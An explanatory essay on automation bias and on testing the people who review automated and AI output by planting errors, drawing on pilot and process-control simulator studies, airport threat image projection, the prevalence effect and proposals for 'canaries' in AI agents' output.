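Long before chatbots, researchers planted faults in automated systems to see whether pilots and plant operators would notice them. Airports later made planted threats a permanent part of security screening. The airports' experience suggests what might happen if companies regularly planted errors in the AI output their staff review.

### A false fire alert in the cockpit

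Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in simulated flights. All had flown "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. At times the automation failed to report a problem, and once it reported an engine fire that didn't exist. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

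Shutting down the engine may have been defensible. An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, while a fire could destroy the aircraft, so a pilot might reasonably act on even a fairly small chance of fire. But checking the other indicators takes little time and would have given the pilot evidence against the alert.

Mosier and colleagues also made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, which had no clear effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may just be more likely to say they feel accountable. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember warning signs that had not been there, which is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of what they checked.

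All these pilots had automation, so the experiment can't show how many problems they would have missed without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that allows this comparison. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Only half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the other instruments were always right.

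| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students scored five points higher overall with the aid, despite doing worse on the 12 events where it failed. By a rough calculation, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on each event it handled properly and lowered accuracy by about 52 on each event it got wrong. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped improving their overall score once it failed on about one event in five.

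The students missed these events even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's reliability. Their average guess was that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. They still relied on it for much of their monitoring.

### Checks made against checks needed

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, measured how much people checked before following instructions, which a count of the wrong instructions they followed doesn't show. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which resembled a small process plant with tanks, valves and gas flows. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps.

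Students could compare each diagnosis with readings such as tank levels and flow rates. A reading appeared only when they clicked on it and vanished after ten seconds, so the computer could log exactly what they had looked at. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need in order to verify it, and scored the student's checking:

verification score = needed readings the student looked at ÷ all readings needed to verify the diagnosis

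Suppose the aid reports a leaking oxygen valve, and confirming the leak takes four readings. A student who looks at two of them scores 0.5. If she also looks at the cabin temperature, which has nothing to do with the leak, her score stays the same, though a simple count of clicks would go up. Counting opened web pages or generic code tests as checks has the same weakness as counting clicks, because the count can include irrelevant ones. The score's drawback is that somebody has to work out in advance which checks matter, which is feasible for a valve but much harder for an AI-written market analysis.

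The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half the students also saw the aid fail in training, where it stayed silent during two of ten faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, stayed silent on the tenth, and was right about the next two. It then missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

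Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent (about 8 of 10) missed the first silent fault, compared with 18 percent (about 2 of 11) of those who had experienced silent faults in training. The two groups did about equally well on the second silent fault. The first group seems to have learned from one failure during the test what the second had learned in training, but in a real plant they would have learned it from a real fault.

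Experiencing silent faults in training didn't help students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74 percent of students ordered the wrong repair, split almost equally between the two groups. On earlier faults, both groups had checked about 60 percent of the needed readings. Bahner and colleagues had found the reverse in a previous experiment, where the failures in training were wrong diagnoses. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

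Practice with faults therefore seems to make people suspicious of the particular kind of fault they practised on. Reviewers trained on invented citations might become excellent at checking citations but still not notice what a summary had left out.

The verification score predicted well who would catch the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, students who later caught it had looked at 89 percent of the needed readings, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every needed reading just beforehand, and either misread the evidence or gave more weight to the aid.

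The experiment had only 23 usable participants. They trained and took the test on the same day, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts and teams as well as novices. The students' results fit that conclusion, since training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it and left another unchanged.

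### Fake weapons in real bags

Airport screeners, the security officers who examine X-ray images of baggage, encounter planted threats in their normal work. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to suggestions about radar operators and factory inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It typically does this to 1 to 4 percent of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examines the X-ray again without the fake item. If it hadn't, staff inspect the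 bag itself.

The system also tells screeners when they have missed a fake item and keeps a running score of the share they find. Under European Union rules, a screener whose score falls below a threshold must take extra training. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Such a score could be unfair because the system picks the fake item, the bag and the position at random. One screener may get a gun in plain view while another gets a bomb seen edge-on behind a laptop. Buser and colleagues used 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to examine how quickly these differences average out. After about 100 fake items, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This held only if the items were hard enough for screeners to miss more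 than a tenth of them, because screeners' scores differ too little on easier items.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for an individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The number of fake items this takes follows from a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, which fitted the airport's data well:

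items needed = 100 × [target reliability × 0.3] ÷ [0.7 × (1 − target reliability)]

By this calculation, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 fake items, and 0.9 requires about 390. At this airport, where 2.9 percent of images contained a fake item, a screener would have to examine about 3,400 bags to see 100 fake items and about 13,000 to see 390. Airport screeners examine that many bags, but few people who review AI output see nearly as many cases.

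A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as a knack for spotting fakes. Buser and colleagues therefore compared screeners' scores on fake items with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores were more likely to detect the real items. An earlier study had found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another, so the larger study considerably strengthens the evidence for a link. Covert tests also use planted threats, but they are much closer to what a smuggler would do.

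Every screener in these data worked with threat image projection, so the data can't show whether the method makes people better at finding real weapons. The usual score also doesn't count false alarms, though some systems can measure them by inserting images of whole prepared bags, including harmless ones.

### Why rare targets are easy to miss

Airports use fake threats both to measure performance and to make threats less rare, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

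The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

Much of the effect comes from a higher criterion, meaning that people need to be more suspicious before they report a target. That is sensible up to a point when targets are rare, but people used to saying "nothing here" may keep saying it when a miss could kill people.

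The prevalence effect is a problem for most experiments on AI assistance, because the AI in them was often wrong on a third or half of the items. If reviewing AI output resembles searching images, the same people would catch a smaller share of errors from an assistant that is wrong 1 percent of the time. It is hard to say how much smaller, because checking a claim against a document differs from looking for a tool in a picture.

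Fake threats can offset only part of the effect. Their rate of 2.9 percent is far closer to the rarest condition in the 2005 experiment than to the condition where half the images contained a target. Screeners may benefit as much from the regular feedback, since they would otherwise almost never find out whether they could spot a bomb.

### How many errors to plant

In tests of reviewers during ordinary work, frequent planted errors can make reviewers more watchful than usual, but rare ones take a long time to produce a usable score.

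Suppose a reviewer checks 50 AI-written summaries a day, and 1 percent of them contain a natural error. The table shows how long it would take to collect her responses to 100 planted errors.

| Summaries with a planted error | Summaries with any error | Working days to reach 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 200 |
| 10% | 11% | 20 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 4 |

If the employer planted one error in every hundred summaries, the reviewer's work would contain twice as many errors as before, and a score would take most of a year. By then, both she and the AI might have changed. Planting one in every ten would give the employer a score within a month, but her work would contain eleven times as many errors as before.

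Pooling results helps if the employer only wants to know how the team performs. At the lowest rate, twenty such reviewers would together see 100 planted errors in ten days, but each would see only five on average, so their individual scores would be nearly meaningless.

The dilemma also matters less if the employer never stops planting errors. Extra vigilance distorts the result of a one-off audit because it will probably fade when the audit ends, but in a permanent programme it is part of the benefit, and the catch rate is measured under people's normal working conditions. That rate also applies to natural errors if they are about as hard to catch as the planted ones and reviewers can't tell the two apart.

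### Canaries for people who supervise AI

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting errors, called *canaries*, in the output of AI agents to test the people who oversee them. An employer could respond to a missed canary by giving the reviewer a break, moving her to other work or retraining her. One advantage is that this wouldn't depend on tired reviewers noticing their own tiredness.

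Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for indirect signs, such as review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. These signs are easier to collect than canary results but harder to interpret because, unlike canaries, they have no known right answer. A reviewer may speed up because she has become more skilled.

They call a missed canary "direct evidence of degraded judgement", which is too strong for a single miss. Suppose alert reviewers catch 80 percent of canaries, tired reviewers catch 50 percent, and reviewers are tired 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 canaries, alert reviewers would get 900 and miss 180, while tired reviewers would get 100 and miss 50. Only 50 of the 230 misses, about 22 percent, would come from tired reviewers.

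A short break takes little time, so giving one after every miss might still be worthwhile. Retraining someone because of a single miss would usually be a mistake. Three misses in a row would be stronger evidence, raising the chance that the reviewer is tired to about 63 percent if her condition stayed the same throughout. But if only one output in a hundred contained a canary, she would have reviewed about 300 outputs by then, probably over several days.

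Mitchell and colleagues made the proposal in a position paper and did not test it. They warn that employers could use the results for performance reviews, and that people might start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully.

### Testing with and without the checker

Gan and Gan propose a protocol that tests reviewers separately from live work, so nobody has to slip errors into that work. It is meant for organisations whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker, such as a program that scans code for faults. The organisation first decides which type of error its reviewers must be able to catch, and what evidence they would still have if the checker stopped working.

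The organisation then collects cases that the reviewers have not seen and that independent experts have judged. If natural errors are too rare, it plants errors of the chosen type in cases known to be sound, and leaves others clean so it can count false alarms. Reviewers judge some cases with the checker and others without it. The organisation also scores the checker alone and repeats the tests over time.

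Comparing the three scores can reveal whether reviewers defer to the checker. In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of d′ add up when two sources of evidence are independent:

(d′ of reviewers with the checker)² = (d′ of reviewers alone)² + (d′ of the checker alone)²

In their illustration, reviewers alone catch 50 percent of errors and raise false alarms on 5 percent of clean cases, which gives a d′ of 1.645, or 2.71 when squared. With the checker, they catch 91 percent at the same false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ of 2.993, or 8.96 when squared. The squares differ by 6.25. If the checker's own d′ is 2.5, whose square is also 6.25, the reviewers are making full use of both its evidence and their own.

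Now suppose the reviewers simply adopted the checker's judgement. Their d′ with the checker would be 2.5, the same as the checker's alone, so they would be adding nothing. They would still catch about 80 percent of errors, up from 50 percent without the checker, and a test that compared only those two figures would make them look successful.

Gan and Gan acknowledge that a shortfall can have causes other than deference. The reviewers and the checker may tend to miss the same errors, or the checker may report only "pass" or "fail" without a confidence level. The organisation would have to look at individual cases to distinguish these causes from deference.

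If the checker's own score falls when the tests are repeated on new cases, the work may have changed in ways the checker can't handle, even though it still appears to function. If the reviewers' score without the checker falls, they may be losing their skill. A test of 200 cases could still miss a gradual decline.

People know when they are taking a test, so their scores show how well they catch errors when they are trying. A reviewer could pass every test and still approve real work without reading it. Canaries, which are faults planted in daily work, show how reviewers normally perform. Gan and Gan also note that planted cases measure only the types of error that someone thought to plant.

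### Detection after doctors get used to AI

The best-known evidence that people may lose the ability to work without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

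A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients if it came from a loss of skill. But the study was observational, so the fall might also have come from doctors making less effort without the AI or seeing different patients.

A difference in patients could have a large effect because nobody knew how many adenomas there were to find. Suppose that 40 percent of patients had an adenoma before the AI arrived and doctors found it in 71 percent of them, which gives the first figure, 28.4 percent. If only 32 percent of later patients had one, equally skilled doctors would produce a figure close to the second. The example is invented, and such a large change in patients would itself need explaining. A test with known cases would avoid the problem.

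Gan and Gan propose a study that would come closer to isolating the cause. Teams would receive an AI checker in random order, so that at any point some would have used it for a long time and others not at all. Researchers would periodically test everyone on cases with known answers, without the checker, and record how much unaided practice each person still got. They could also give some randomly chosen teams extra training to see whether it prevents a decline.

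### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias and to interpret, override or disregard the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article requires an organisation to plant errors or sets a catch rate that overseers must reach. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how people are to stay competent when AI does the routine work.

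Awareness of automation bias is a weak standard if the aim is to catch mistakes. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid gave wrong instructions and underestimated its reliability, yet they followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong instructions. An organisation that wanted evidence of its overseers' competence could voluntarily test them with planted errors.

### Keeping planted errors out of real work

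The bomb planted in an airport screening test is only an image on the screen, so it can't get on the plane if the screener misses it. A planted error in a document is harder to contain. If a hospital put a wrong dose into an AI-drafted message and the doctor missed it, the error could reach the patient.

One safeguard is software that holds the message until the doctor has decided what to do with it, then reveals the planted error and restores the original draft. This works only if the error doesn't leave the system before then. A manager might copy a planted sales figure into her notes while reading a summary, or mention it to a colleague on the phone. An AI agent might base its next step on a planted mistake before anyone has reviewed it. Where such leaks could do serious harm, separate test cases are safer.

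Airport screeners examine a bag again once the fake item is gone, and reviewers should do the same with a document once the planted error is removed. Otherwise, a doctor who finds a planted dosing error may feel that she has done her job and overlook a real error two lines below.

Planting errors also means deceiving staff, at least about individual cases. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the airport monitored them with fake items, but not which bags would contain one. An employer could also announce the practice but keep the timing secret. The announcement may make people more watchful, but that isn't a drawback in a permanent programme. Staff who discovered secret tests would have good reason to resent them, and might waste time wondering whether each odd sentence had been planted.

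If rewards or penalties depend on how many planted errors a reviewer catches, the score also has to count false alarms against her. Even then, she may put her effort into recognising planted errors. For example, if she notices that they are always altered numbers, she will check the numbers and skim the rest.

Screeners have learned to recognise fakes in a similar way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) describes fake bombs that appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed items. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same team, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, measured how much such flaws help screeners. They had 83 screeners search images from a real airport, and about one in six of the images contained such a flaw.

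Screeners detected fake items at an odd angle about 6.5 percentage points more often, while an impossible position made no clear difference. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8 percent of fake items instead of 11.7 percent, so the odd angles inflated the detection rate only slightly. The flaws appeared in 7 percent of images with fakes in bags, compared with 45 percent of those with fakes among loose items in a tray, so airports could avoid many of them by putting the fakes in bags.

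Planted errors in text might give themselves away more or less often than that. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio that could help to find out. It was designed for AI-written software, where the reviewer may be a person or another AI:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the AI's own flaws ÷ miss rate on flaws planted independently

If reviewers miss 45 percent of the AI's own flaws and 30 percent of the planted ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 1.5. Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the AI share blind spots. It could also mean that reviewers have learned to recognise the planted flaws, or that the AI's own flaws are harder to see. If the ratio started near 1 and rose over the months while the AI and the kind of work stayed the same, that would suggest reviewers had learned to recognise the planted flaws.

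To calculate the ratio, an organisation has to know how many natural errors its reviewers missed. An airport can get comparable information by sending someone through the checkpoint with a real knife. A company would have to pay independent experts to recheck a random sample of approved work, without telling them which parts the first reviewers questioned.
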